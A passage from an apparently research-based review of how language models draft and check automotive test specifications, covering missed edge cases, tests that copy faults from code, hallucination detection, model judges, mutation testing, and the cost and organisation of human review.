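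| Boundary value | Share covered |
|---|---|
| Empty input | 39% |
| Missing value (null) | 35% |
| Negative number | 24% |

If vehicle tests follow the same pattern, a model should find the boundary at 60 km/h, because the number is in the requirement. It would be more likely to miss a reversing car or a camera that sends no lane-marking data. No automotive study has measured this, and a requirement is a different kind of source from a program, so the comparison is only a reason to look for such cases.

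Models can also miss a case that is easy to see in the requirements. In *From What to How* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote tests for a system with confirmed, cancelled and pending states. It tested the first two but consistently missed the pending state. It also wrote several equivalent tests, so more tests from the same model would not necessarily have filled the gap. A draft for the child presence function could similarly test a driver who responds and a driver who never does, but omit one who responds while the car is switching from one warning to the next.

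A draft can also miss a case by overlooking a link between requirements. In the CairoMotive study, one requirement for the parking system is that the display react to an input within 200 milliseconds, and another is that text and voice guidance be available in several languages. Separate tests would probably measure the reaction time in the default language and then check that every language is available. A display that took half a second to react in one of the other languages would pass both tests. The study's integration test measures the reaction time in each language.

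In this example, each requirement was drafted correctly on its own, so a reviewer who reads one draft at a time has nothing to correct. A reviewer can notice the missing test only by considering the requirements together.

### When the draft follows faulty code

A test should check the car's behavior against the requirement. If the model drafting the test also sees the car's code, it may take the expected result from the code instead, and any fault in that code can then become part of the expected result.

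Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They used short C programs from programming contests, not vehicle software. Each model received a task description and an incorrect program for that task, but was not told that the program was wrong. It then had to write a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. The tool Frama-C tried to prove that the program met the specification. Since all 903 programs were wrong, a faithful specification should always make the proof fail.

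| Result for 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the task, proof fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Proof fails, but the specification is wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled by the faulty program, proof succeeds | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak to expose the fault, proof succeeds | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Not possible to classify | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

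Only about a quarter of the programs received a faithful specification. Faulty code clearly misled the models in only 3% to 5% of all specifications. Many other specifications had invalid syntax, and GPT-5.5 often wrote specifications too complex for the researchers' method to classify.

The few specifications that follow the faulty code are dangerous, as are the weak ones, because they lead the tool to declare a faulty program correct. This happened for 83 programs with GPT-5.4-mini, 69 with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 33 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5, the newer and larger model, had the fewest false passes, but 27 of its 33 came from specifications that followed the faulty code. As models improve, weak specifications may become rarer while those that follow faulty code remain.

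The exact numbers are uncertain. The researchers sorted the specifications automatically by running test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human analysts' judgments on a sample of 150. The researchers also switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The models might separate the task from the program more reliably with that mode on.

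A more elaborate method slightly raised the share of faithful specifications across the three models, from 25% to 29%. The model first worked out the expected behaviour from the task description alone, before seeing the program. It then revised its specification for up to three rounds, using the checking tool's output. For GPT-5.5, the share was highest after one round and then fell. A failed proof may mean that either the specification or the program is wrong, and a model that wrongly treats the specification as the error will change a correct one until it matches the faulty program.

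Models make this error more often when they have no requirement to work from. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, put small faults into 145 past changes to three open-source programs, keeping only faults that the existing tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then wrote tests from the faulty code. Depending on the program, between 8.4% and 16.9% of the tests had the faulty behaviour as their expected result, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

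In one case, a fault had reversed a check for a missing setting, so that an ordinary call to the program produced an error. The model wrote a test that expects this error, so the test passes now and will fail once an engineer repairs the program. The engineer then has to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong. Between 83% and 91% of such tests still enforced the fault after all the later changes that Charoosaei and colleagues followed.

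The set-up makes this result likely, because the model had to revise each test until it passed on the code it was given. Tools of this kind usually discard tests that keep failing, including the few that would have revealed the fault. A carmaker that drafts tests from requirements does not have to work this way, but a coding assistant that can read the function's source code easily could.

The obvious remedy is to hide the code from the model. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested this with ten real bugs and five models. The models were given only a requirement, and their expected results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test, though accuracy varied widely between bugs and models. However, the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the faulty program with the repaired one, so it described exactly the behaviour that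 the repair changed, which few real requirements do. Giving the model a description along with the code seems to help less. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), which also used five models, concludes that adding a description "might slightly help" and that people still have to check the expected results.

An engineer can still introduce the code's fault into a draft written from the requirement alone. Suppose the draft correctly gives the climate control's expected start time as five minutes, but the car starts it after six, so the test fails. If the engineer assumes the model made a mistake and changes the expected time to six minutes, the test will pass on the faulty code, just as it would if the model had copied the time from that code.

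## Which errors can automatic checks find?

The failed run in this example was a correct alarm from an automatic check. A program can apply such checks to every draft before an engineer reads it. The table lists six of them, from weakest to strongest, and shows which errors from the previous section each can and cannot find.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the draft parse? | Broken notation | All nine types |
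| Do its signals exist? | Invented signal names | Valid names for the wrong signal, and anything unrelated to names |
| Does it run, and pass on a working function? | Invented limits, wrong signals and omitted set-up steps that make a correct function fail | Missing cases, vague oracles, swapped events, lost links |
| Does the requirement support its details? | Invented numbers, conditions, actions and components | Omitted conditions, missing cases, vague oracles, swapped events |
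| Does a second model object? | Any error visible in the text, but unreliably | Misreadings that both models share |
| Does the test detect planted faults? | Vague oracles, swapped events, missing cases | Agreement with faulty code, misread requirements, kinds of fault that nobody planted |

### Syntax, signal names and trial runs

A parser checks that a draft follows the rules of its notation. Developers can make this check almost unnecessary by restricting the model's output to a fixed data format. *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (2026) did this for 107 requirements, so every scenario had a valid structure by design. However, a parser also accepts vague steps such as "Then the climate control works properly", because they are valid Gherkin.

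The next check looks up each signal name in the catalogue. If the catalogue also lists data types and permitted values, the program can reject a draft that sets an on/off signal to 22. A stricter program could warn when a test sets an output of the function under test. That would catch a test that switches on the climate control itself instead of leaving that to the function, but someone first has to mark which signals are outputs.

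A trial run mainly catches errors that cause false failures. It needs a function that already works, which a project may not have when it drafts its tests.

Generated code can run successfully and still misstate the request, as a study from another field shows. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), three models built interactive dashboards from business questions. Depending on the model, 17% to 45% of attempts produced no working dashboard. The working dashboards looked plausible, but when the question included constraints, up to 58.2% misstated or omitted them. Finding these errors required reading the code line by line. When the models first wrote a structured specification, each error belonged to a named part, such as the objective or a constraint. Targeted repairs then raised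 the share of correct specifications from 52% to 80%.

Some teams also measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) points out that this measure cannot show whether the tests capture the requirements, edge cases and error conditions. For example, a test can execute the climate control code without checking what the code does.

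### CairoMotive's hallucination detector

CairoMotive's detector, described in *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements*, compares the details of a draft with the requirements. It treats each kind of detail differently:

- For numbers and named things, it looks for a match in the linked requirements, then in the context from the same group, then in references from the whole set. Numbers may differ within a tolerance.
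- For actions that control the car, it reduces verbs to their dictionary form and flags any safety-critical verb missing from the linked requirements.
- For operating conditions, it measures how similar in meaning the condition is to the source text and flags those with too little support.

The detector flags a whole test if it flags any detail in it. The engineers ran it on drafts that the model wrote from a single requirement and on drafts that the model wrote with the group's summary and related requirements as well.

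| Set | Tests flagged, without → with context | Flagged details per test, without → with context |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 25.1% → 10.4% | 0.32 → 0.19 |
| D2 | 51.5% → 16.0% | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| D3 (parking) | 28.2% → 11.1% | 0.32 → 0.14 |
| D4 | 11.9% → 10.0% | 0.15 → 0.13 |
| D5 | 17.2% → 11.2% | 0.18 → 0.15 |
| D6 | 10.5% → 10.0% | 0.11 → 0.10 |
| D7 | 13.2% → 9.9% | 0.15 → 0.14 |
| Unweighted mean | 22.5% → 11.2% | 0.27 → 0.19 |

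The mean share of flagged tests halved, but about 85% of the drop came from the three smallest sets. In D6, which has over 600 tests, the share barely changed. The paper reports an average improvement of 17.09% for this column, which matches neither the mean difference of 11.3 percentage points nor the mean relative reduction of 38%.

The number of flagged details fell by only 28%. In D2, flagged tests averaged 1.3 such details without context and 3.2 with it. Context therefore eliminated many of the drafts with a single unsupported detail.

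Part of the improvement may also come from how the detector works. It accepts a number or name found anywhere in the wider context, and the model with context was given much of that material. For example, the model might draft a climate control test that requires a reaction "within 10 seconds", a limit that belongs to the sensor check at the start of the sequence. The detector can accept this limit because it appears in a related requirement, even though it is wrong for the climate control. The error is also harder to notice because the number looks familiar.

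CairoMotive did not compare the detector's flags with human judgement. The three engineers in the study rated only the summaries of the groups, so nobody knows how many flags were false alarms or how many hallucinations the detector missed. To find out, people would have to label a sample of both flagged and unflagged drafts. *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that human rating is feasible for hundreds of scenarios. It used models to rate Gherkin scenarios and also had six people rate 600 of the 1,500 scenarios, with two people rating each.

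The paper calls the share of unflagged tests "faithfulness" and reports it as about 90%. That term is too broad, because the detector looks only for unsupported additions. A draft that leaves out the battery limit but adds nothing unsupported still counts as faithful.

### Bosch's reflection agent and text similarity

A second model can be used to check for omissions as well as additions. Milchevski and colleagues tried this at Bosch with a "reflection agent" that reviews and revises a drafted specification. They measured its effect on the same 98 specifications as before, for all five kinds of prompt.

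| The first model receives | ROUGE-L, before → after review | GPT-4o's rating, before → after review |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 12.75 → 10.43 | 20.52 → 23.64 |
| Also the test purpose | 14.47 → 13.25 | 18.96 → 18.76 |
| Also an example found through similar requirements | 37.53 → 29.19 | 28.76 → 29.89 |
| Also an example found through a similar purpose | 44.46 → 33.15 | 33.71 → 32.06 |
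| Also an instruction to follow ISO standards | 44.12 → 32.87 | 34.74 → 31.75 |

ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a draft shares with the existing specification, fell every time. GPT-4o's rating rose twice and fell three times, mostly by small amounts. Milchevski and colleagues conclude that the agent's revision was worse than the first draft, and suggest that the agent followed guidelines too cautiously and wrote more stiffly than Bosch's testers. If that is right, the fall in ROUGE-L reflects a change of style and does not show whether the agent corrected any errors. Determining that would require counting the errors before and after the review.

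Improving a draft can lower its similarity to an old test. If a draft exactly matches an old 100-word test specification and a reviewer adds a 25-word step that tests the boundary at 60 km/h, ROUGE-L drops from 100 to 89. A wrong expected result may change only one word and lower the score far less.

Measures that compare meaning avoid some of these problems. *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* reports that, by such a measure, the scenarios covered 94.3% of the requirements' content, and that a word-matching method underestimated this by 22 points. But a scenario counts as covering a requirement if the two are about the same thing, so "the climate control is on" could count as covering "the climate control is off." Bosch's researchers also used BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. Drafts written from the requirements alone scored 82 out of 100, even though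 GPT-4o rated them very poorly, and the best drafts scored 90.

Comparing a test with an old one also assumes that the old test is right and that there is only one good way to write it. Milchevski and colleagues themselves note that one test purpose can lead to several valid specifications.

### Asking a model for a verdict

A reviewing model can also give a yes or no answer. For *AutoComply*, a master's thesis written in Gothenburg with Volvo, Sood and Sprenger (2024) asked two open models whether a test script satisfies a requirement. They used 200 requirements and the scripts that people had linked to them. For each correct pair, they added two wrong pairs, one with a random script and one with a script that shared a signal name with the correct script.

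The best set-up used Mixtral 8x7B and gave the right answer in 73% of cases. A simple program that answered yes whenever a signal name from the script appeared in the requirement reached 72%, and always answering no would have reached 67%. Mixtral accepted only 38% of the correct pairs. In the same set-up, the other model, CodeLlama 34B, accepted 96% of the correct pairs but also 78% of the wrong ones.

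Sood and Sprenger then changed the scripts and recorded how often a yes from Mixtral became a no.

| Change to the script | Should a yes become a no? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole test phase | Yes | 80% |
| Replace the signal names | Yes | 49% |
| Replace the values | Usually | 21% |
| Replace the comparison operators | Usually | 13% |
| Remove the comments | No | 58% |

Removing the comments changed more verdicts than replacing every signal name, although comments have no effect on what a test does. The model evidently relied on the developer's description of the test, and it gave the least weight to the values and comparisons, which make up the oracle. Tests drafted by a language model also come with confident descriptions.

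Both models are far behind current ones, so the accuracy figures are of historical interest, but the method is still useful. A team can take a test it knows to be right, change "5 minutes" to "50 minutes", and see whether its current reviewer notices. It can also test the effect of length, since Mixtral was right 93% of the time on very short artificial scripts but only 79% when the same lines were placed inside a longer, unrelated script.

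Newer models do better but still wrongly accept some items and wrongly reject others. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), gpt5.3-codex judged 527 formal specifications it had written for programming problems. The researchers had also checked each one with concrete test cases.

| Result of the test cases | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 336 specifications pass | 310 | 26 |
| 191 specifications fail | 49 | 142 |

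Before the review, 36% of the specifications were wrong, compared with 14% of those the model accepted. The model is a useful screen because it removes most of the bad specifications and few good ones, but it would be a poor final judge because of the errors that remain. *Bias in the Loop*, published in April 2026, similarly describes model judges in software engineering as "promising but fragile". On average they come close to human preferences, but their verdicts depend on the model, the form of the task and the wording of the prompt.

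Models used as checkers also differ in whether they more often miss real defects or reject correct work. According to *RTLReviewBench* (2026), models that review hardware designs written in code rarely miss a bug but routinely reject correct designs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports a similar tendency to overcorrect when models judge whether a program meets its requirement. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), models looking for defects in requirements were better at avoiding false alarms than at finding real problems, and their answers varied between repeated runs. A team therefore has to measure both kinds of error on its own drafts. False rejections matter because reviewers who see too many will start to ignore the tool.

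*RTLReviewBench* found that asking a model for its reasoning before its verdict was the most effective change. It also recommends combining different models, or settling disagreements by simulation, rather than asking one model several times. The models' explanations also need checking, especially those from a model that rejects often.

Models seem to check better when they are asked precise questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), models judged software designs against explicit criteria. On 852 judgments, a single model verdict agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as the two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). For the climate control scenario, a criterion could be "the test waits five minutes without a response and does not start the climate control itself". A model could probably check that well, but writing the criterion is already much of the work of writing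 the oracle.

Without a criterion or a requirement, a model's verdict on a test rests on what the model learned in training. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed studies in which models write or act as oracles, which decide whether a test passes. They found that just over half of these oracles use no specification, and they suggest asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. For a safety requirement, this should be a sentence in the requirement or in a standard.

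### The mutation score

The strongest automatic check is mutation testing, which runs a test rather than judging its text. Engineers make copies of a working function, put one small fault into each copy to create a "mutant", and run the test on the original and on every mutant. The test detects a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

mutation score = mutants detected / mutants planted

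Mutants that behave exactly like the original do not count, because no test could detect them. For example, if a car reports its speed in whole numbers, changing "greater than 60" to "at least 61" has no effect.

The climate control requirement can serve as an example, with one fault planted in each of three copies. The first copy has a timer of 10 minutes instead of 5. The second has an inverted condition, so it acts only if the driver responds. The third lacks the command that starts the climate control. The table compares the hand-written scenario with the September 2025 draft, whose own code switches on the climate control. The comparison assumes that all versions clear the child-detected signal after an acknowledgment, as that draft expects.

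| Version | Climate control at 4 min 59 s | At 5 min 1 s | Hand-written scenario | Faulty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | off | on | pass | pass |
| 10-minute timer | off | off | **fail** | pass |
| Inverted condition | off | off | **fail** | pass |
| Missing climate action | off | off | **fail** | pass |

The hand-written scenario detects all three faults, while the draft detects none. Both tests parse, run and pass on a correct car, so the first three checks would not have distinguished them.

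The perfect score depends on the choice of faults. All three mutants leave the climate control off at 5 minutes 1 second, so the second row of the scenario catches them all and the first row adds nothing. A fourth mutant with a 1-minute timer would fail only the first row. A fifth, which starts the climate control even if the driver has responded in time, would pass both rows because the driver in this scenario never responds. With all five mutants, the scenario would score 80%, and the surviving mutant would show that a test in which the driver responds in time is missing.

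A model can use surviving mutants in the same way. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes a system in which two models take turns, one writing tests and the other writing faults, so that each has to improve. The system found more real defects in ordinary software than earlier methods did. For vehicle tests, an engineer would have to confirm that each new expected result comes from the requirement.

Mutation testing treats the original function as correct. Suppose the car should wait five minutes but waits six, and the test expects six. A mutant that changes the six to five corrects the fault, but the test fails on it, which raises the test's score. A high score can therefore mean that a test enforces a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues found a possible warning sign in tests written from faulty code. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault expected the program to raise an error, compared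 with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. An automatic check could flag tests that expect an error for closer reading.

The method also takes time. At ten minutes per run of the climate control scenario, 100 mutants would occupy a hardware bench for almost 17 hours. A software simulation can be faster, but the carmaker needs a version of the function that it can change, which a supplier may not provide.

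### How many faults do drafted tests detect?

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) measured fault detection using real mistakes. The study used 43 requirements for simple systems such as a course register. Over the years, students had tried to write these requirements in Alloy, a formal language, and had produced thousands of wrong versions. Given only the requirement and a description of the data, GPT-5 wrote examples that the requirement should allow and examples that it should forbid. The researchers then checked how many of the wrong versions these examples exposed.

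| Examples per requirement | Requirements with only valid examples | Wrong versions missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 allowed, 1 forbidden | 41 of 43 | 38.1% |
| 2 allowed, 2 forbidden | 34 of 43 | 17.0% |
| 3 allowed, 3 forbidden | 36 of 43 | 9.9% |
| 4 allowed, 4 forbidden | 35 of 43 | 7.5% |
| 5 allowed, 5 forbidden | 35 of 43 | 6.4% |

One rule is that only students can enroll in courses. The most common mistake was to forbid professors from enrolling, although in this system a professor can also be a student. GPT-5's first pair of examples did not expose this mistake because the allowed example had a student who was not a professor, and the forbidden one had a professor who was not a student. To distinguish the correct rule from the mistaken one, an example needs an enrolled person who is both a student and a professor, or neither.

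The first few examples helped a great deal, and further ones helped less. Even with ten examples, GPT-5 exposed every wrong version for only five requirements. Four well-chosen examples would have been enough for most requirements, but choosing them requires knowing the mistakes in advance.

The averages are somewhat favourable because they leave out every requirement for which GPT-5 wrote an invalid example. Some of those requirements were probably the ambiguous ones. In three runs with six examples per requirement, 14 examples contradicted the intended meaning, and nine of these concerned the rule that a professor cannot teach colleagues. GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but the rule meant those who teach the same course. It made this mistake in all three runs, so asking the same model again would not have revealed it. Many students had misread the rule the same way.

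These requirements involve no timers or signals. *STMutants* (2026) is closer to vehicles because it uses control programs for industrial machines, and some of those programs depend on timing. Its planted faults include changed comparisons and inverted conditions, like two of the three faults in the climate control example. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests. A carmaker could use the same design for its own functions.

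No automotive study from 2026 appears to have published a mutation score for drafted tests. The closest automotive result is still Volvo's 2025 trial, in which the tool found all 38 faulty APIs among 109. Those faults arose during development, which makes them a better test than planted ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, artificial faults made the reviewing models look better than they were, because the models caught them while missing other bugs. Carmakers have records of faults from earlier projects and could put them back into a simulated function to test the drafts against mistakes that engineers have made.

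## How is human review organised, and what does it cost?

Automatic checks leave misread requirements and many wrong expected results for a person to find. The reviewer can check every intermediate result, only the finished test, or mainly the tests where a mistake would matter most.

| | After every step | Finished test only | In proportion to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Usually the developer who runs the tool | A test engineer or an expert on the function | A person for critical tests, mostly programs for the rest |
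| What they see | Each table, purpose, scenario, signal list and program | The requirement and the complete test | The complete test, if it is critical |
| What they may change | Any result, before the next step uses it | The test, or they may reject it | The same, for the tests that reach them |
| What the record needs | Edits and an approval for each step | One draft, its edits and one verdict | Also the risk class and who chose it |

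The last row lists what each arrangement would need. The published studies mostly describe the review and leave out the record-keeping.

### Review after every step

In Bosch's tool, described by Milchevski and colleagues, the developer chooses examples, edits the test design and selects purposes. The developer can also filter the search results, pick a design technique that the tool did not suggest, reword the purposes, and refine and extend the finished specification.

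Rewording a purpose matters because the prompt for the last step forbids the model to change the purpose "as it comes from the user". A developer who corrects "below 60 km/h" to "60 km/h or below" can expect the correction to survive. But the same instruction also forbids the model to correct a mistake that the developer overlooks.

The developer reviews the test design before the reflection agent checks it against standards such as ISO 26262. If the agent's criticism leads to a new version, the developer will have approved a design that the next step doesn't use. Running the agent first would avoid this.

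The Req2Road pipeline also has reviews between its steps. Reviewers correct the Gherkin before a model adds signal names, then check the signals, and finally check the code before it goes into the test project. Zyberaj and colleagues assume a reviewer who knows the child presence function, can interpret signal descriptions and can write automated tests in Python. Few people may have all these skills. An expert on the function would question a wait of 50 minutes in the scenario but might not notice that the code for that line never waits. If a company splits the work between two people, they also need time to explain the test to each other.

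Newer models have removed some of the clerical work. When GPT-4o wrote the code, reviewers had to add requirement identifiers by hand and make some step names match the scenario. Zyberaj and colleagues did not see this problem in their later experiments.

For safety-critical projects, they recommend approval gates, which a draft can pass only after a successful check. They did not test these gates.

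| Stage | Recommended control |
|---|---|
| Every call to a model | Log the prompt and the model version |
| Gherkin | Check its structure against a schema |
| Signals | Look up every name in the catalogue |
| Test code | Run it in an isolated environment |
| Release | Require human approval of every test that affects the release |

Only the last check requires a person. The others take little effort, but a scenario that itself starts the climate control would pass all of them.

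Human review takes time on every draft but saves time only when it catches an error. Suppose a developer needs 2 minutes to check a decision table, and a wrong table would later require 40 minutes of repairs to four specifications. The check saves time overall if it prevents such repairs for more than one table in 20. This calculation leaves out the larger benefit of preventing a false pass, which is hard to express in minutes.

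### Review of the finished test

*EmbC-Test* (Harnot, Komarnicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Hydac Software uses to test embedded C programs, which run on control units. The tool sends a requirement, related source code and older tests to a cloud model, which writes the new test. Engineers then review and correct it. After the test runs, another AI tool compares the logs with the requirements and writes a report.

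Two experts rated the tests and chose to accept, modify or reject each one. In the best set-up, they accepted 38.9% unchanged, wanted changes to 55.6%, and found that 5.6% needed rewriting. These percentages correspond to 7, 10 and 1 out of 18 judgments, and the average ratings also fit a sample of that size. Harnot and colleagues combine the first two groups into a "94.4% test usability rate", but most of the usable tests still needed work. Because the model's input includes the source code, the reviewer has to check the expected values against the requirement rather than the code.

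Many companies already review finished tests written by people. *AI-driven Software Validation* (Bogosavljevic and Malmqvist, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, describes the process at an automotive company. The test team writes a specification and a script for each approved requirement, and an internal review checks the logic and compliance with company guidelines. Drafts from a model could go through the same review.

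To assess such drafts, the students built a tool that showed a requirement with two specifications side by side, one written by an engineer and the other by Mistral-7B, a small open model. The tool hid which was which. The company's engineers scored how well each specification matched the requirement, how clear it was and how useful it would be in practice. The model's drafts usually scored lower, though some tied with the human versions. Hiding the origin makes this comparison fairer than most, but the sample was small, and the students could use only one model because the company had to approve each one.

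A program can screen the tests before the engineer sees them. Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, tried this with drafts for a lane keeping function. Its program checks whether each test has all the attributes that standards such as ISO 26262 require, and it can request a new draft if any are missing. The institute also gives five example criteria for correctness, including simple language, specific steps and clearly defined inputs. None of them covers whether the expected result agrees with the requirement, so an engineer who used only those five could approve a well-written test whose expected result is wrong.

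Reviewing only the finished test is easier to organise, but the reviewer may not see the choices that led to it. *LLMCFG-TGen* (2025), for example, describes a pipeline that turns a use case into a flow chart, derives a test from each path and then presents the tests to the user for confirmation. The tests alone would not reveal a branch missing from the chart, so the user should see the chart as well.

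### Review in proportion to risk

Santana, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Software Testing with Large Language Models*, interviewed 15 testers from several industries between October 2024 and January 2025. One way they described of coping with unreliable output was to automate low-risk cases and keep human review for critical tests. Nine of the 15 testers reported saving time, and nine reported inaccurate or invented output. Three worried that relying too much on the tools would make them lose their own judgment.

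The sample probably over-represents people who are satisfied with the tools. Santana and colleagues contacted more than 45 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or company restrictions on language models. Such restrictions are probably common where carmakers work on unreleased functions.

One tester said of reviewing a model's suggestion, "if it makes sense, you use it." This is a poor rule for a safety function because the dangerous drafts make sense at first reading, as the September 2025 scenario for the child presence function did. The rule may be enough for a draft that someone will soon correct anyway.

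A carmaker could base the level of review on the ASIL of the requirement. A test that checks several requirements should take the highest level among them, and a person should confirm the classification, since a wrong one removes the review altogether. The recommendation in *Req2Road* depends instead on whether the test affects a release. Under that rule, a developer could try out an unreviewed draft, but someone would have to approve it before its result counted. The two criteria work well together, because even a test of a minor function can hold up or permit a release.

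Volvo's tool for testing a truck's web server can run its tests without anyone reading them first, and no person sees a false pass. In a comparison on ten APIs, the tool found all five faulty ones, as did both engineers who wrote tests by hand. This gives Wang and colleagues some support for leaving out the review, but only for a server that passes values along.

### What to record

A record of the review lets somebody else work out later how a test came about. For the climate control scenario, it could look like this invented example:

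| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Req_CPDS_04.1, with its version and full text |
| Model | Exact version and settings |
| Prompt | The complete text, including retrieved passages and examples |
| Draft | The scenario as the model wrote it |
| Edit | Moved the climate control from When to Then, because the car must start it |
| Approval | Reviewer, date and the exact version of the test |

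The record has to include the requirement's version because the text can change while the identifier stays the same, as happened with Req_CPDS_04.2. It has to include the draft as well as the prompt because the same prompt can produce a different draft the next time. If a team finds that one model version often swaps events and expected results, it can use the model entry to find the other tests that version drafted and review them again.

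The difference between a draft test and its corrected version is the only direct evidence of what the reviewer found, and it also shows whether a new model's drafts need fewer corrections. Edits are still what teams are most likely to leave out of the record, because the corrected test seems to make the draft worthless. Adding a reason for the edit, such as "the car must start it", takes a few seconds and stops the next engineer from undoing the change.

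Approval should apply to one exact version. If the model later writes new code for an approved scenario, that code needs its own approval. Existing tools can link each approval to a version, but people have to maintain the links. At the company in the Lund thesis, engineers did not always link requirements to their specifications, so some requirements had no recorded test.

### The cost of Req2Road's review

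Zyberaj and colleagues give approximate times from their review notes, so their figures are more useful than guesses made afterwards. The table applies these times to all 36 requirements, assuming one scenario for each.

| Work | Minutes each | Total for 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Review and correct the Gherkin | 1 to 5 | 0.6 to 3.0 hours |
| Check the signals | 1 to 3 | 0.6 to 1.8 hours |
| Adapt the code and check the oracle | 5 to 20 | 3.0 to 12.0 hours |
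| **Total** | **7 to 28** | **4.2 to 16.8 hours** |

The code accounts for about 70% of the time at both ends of the range. Better Gherkin drafts would therefore save little time unless they also led to better code.

The total is an extrapolation, and the times for code may come from few scenarios because Zyberaj and colleagues had a working function only for the climate control step. Assuming one scenario per requirement is also optimistic, because a time limit needs a test on each side and an "or" condition needs several. With two separate scenarios per requirement, the range becomes 7.8 to 30.6 hours. The researchers also often had to clarify vague requirements, and that time would be extra if the notes don't include it.

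Matching the depth of review to each requirement's risk would reduce the total review time. If 12 of the 36 requirements are critical and get the full review, and a person checks only the Gherkin for the other 24, the review would take 1.8 to 7.6 hours, less than half as long as fully reviewing all 36. But nobody would read the code or check the signals for those 24 requirements.

Fraunhofer IESE assumes that writing a test case by hand takes 5 to 10 minutes, or 3 to 6 hours for 36 test cases. The review times from *Req2Road* are longer, but they also include finding the right signals and getting a program to run. An engineer who writes the test cases by hand still has to do that work, and a colleague still has to review the result.

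The Gherkin review alone is closer to the same work, at 0.6 to 3 hours against 3 to 6. The comparison is still loose, because one figure comes from notes on a particular function and the other is a general assumption. The institute also estimates more than twenty person-days for a system with about 500 requirements. At 5 to 10 minutes per test case, that works out at roughly two to four test cases per requirement, rather than one.

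### Savings that nobody timed

Estimates of manual work differ so much that they can make almost any tool look good or bad.

| Source | Work done by hand | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer IESE | One test case | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Harnot and colleagues | One automated test in Hydac's framework | About 1 hour |
| Wang and colleagues | All 5 to 30 tests for one API | Usually about 2 hours, but from 0.1 to 3 working days |

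At Hydac's rate, 36 tests would take 36 hours, and the review times from *Req2Road* would mean a saving of 53% to 88%. At Fraunhofer IESE's rate, the same review times would mean anything from a small saving to a large loss. A company that wants to know its own saving has to measure how long its engineers take now, including when they use shortcuts. At the company in the Lund thesis, for example, engineers often copy the structure of an old specification and change the parameter names.

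At Bosch, ten experienced test developers tried the tool in a total of 87 runs. They rated each component from 1 to 5:

| Component | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Search for similar requirements | 3.0 |
| Test design | 3.0 |
| Purposes and scenarios | 3.4 |
| Test specification | 3.2 |

The developers estimated that the tool saved them 30% to 40% of the usual time on average. Milchevski and colleagues write in their abstract that the study "demonstrates" this reduction, but nobody timed the work with or without the tool. The estimate is still plausible, because even a mediocre draft can save typing and searching. It would not include the time somebody else spent months later fixing an error that a developer overlooked. The drafting model was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

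Hydac's estimate is more detailed. For 57 requirements, Harnot and colleagues estimate that the work takes 57 hours by hand and 19.2 hours with the tool, a saving of 66%. They base this on the experts' verdicts and an estimated average time for corrections. Allowing half an hour for each modified test, one hour for each rewritten test and 13 minutes for generating all of them gives the same 19.2 hours. If that is how they calculated it, the estimate includes no time for the 22 or so accepted tests, although someone had to read them before accepting them. Ten minutes of reading for each of the 57 tests would add 9.5 hours and lower the saving to about 50%.

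Fonseca, Lima and Faria (2025), in *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models*, tested a tool on 13 development tasks for BMW's phone app, which is not a safety-critical function. It produced the tests for each feature in under five minutes, and the practitioners they surveyed often reported saving a full working day per feature. The five minutes include only machine time, and about a fifth of the generated classes that represent the app's screens needed manual edits before they ran.

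Repairing drafts can take up much of the saving when few of them run. Karlsson, Lindmaa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Automotive Test Case Generation*, used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to write hardware-in-the-loop tests for Volvo Trucks' test framework. Their study was action research, in which researchers work inside an organisation and improve their method from one round to the next. On the server that runs the tests automatically, 23% of the generated tests passed in the first round and 36% in the second. An engineer would have to find out whether each of the others failed because of the draft, the test bench or the function being tested.

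### Timed comparisons with manual work

No study appears to have compared how long engineers take to write tests for a vehicle function by hand with how long they take to review drafts from a language model. Zyberaj and colleagues leave a controlled comparison to future work. The Lund students planned to measure the time saved but give no figure for it in their conclusions.

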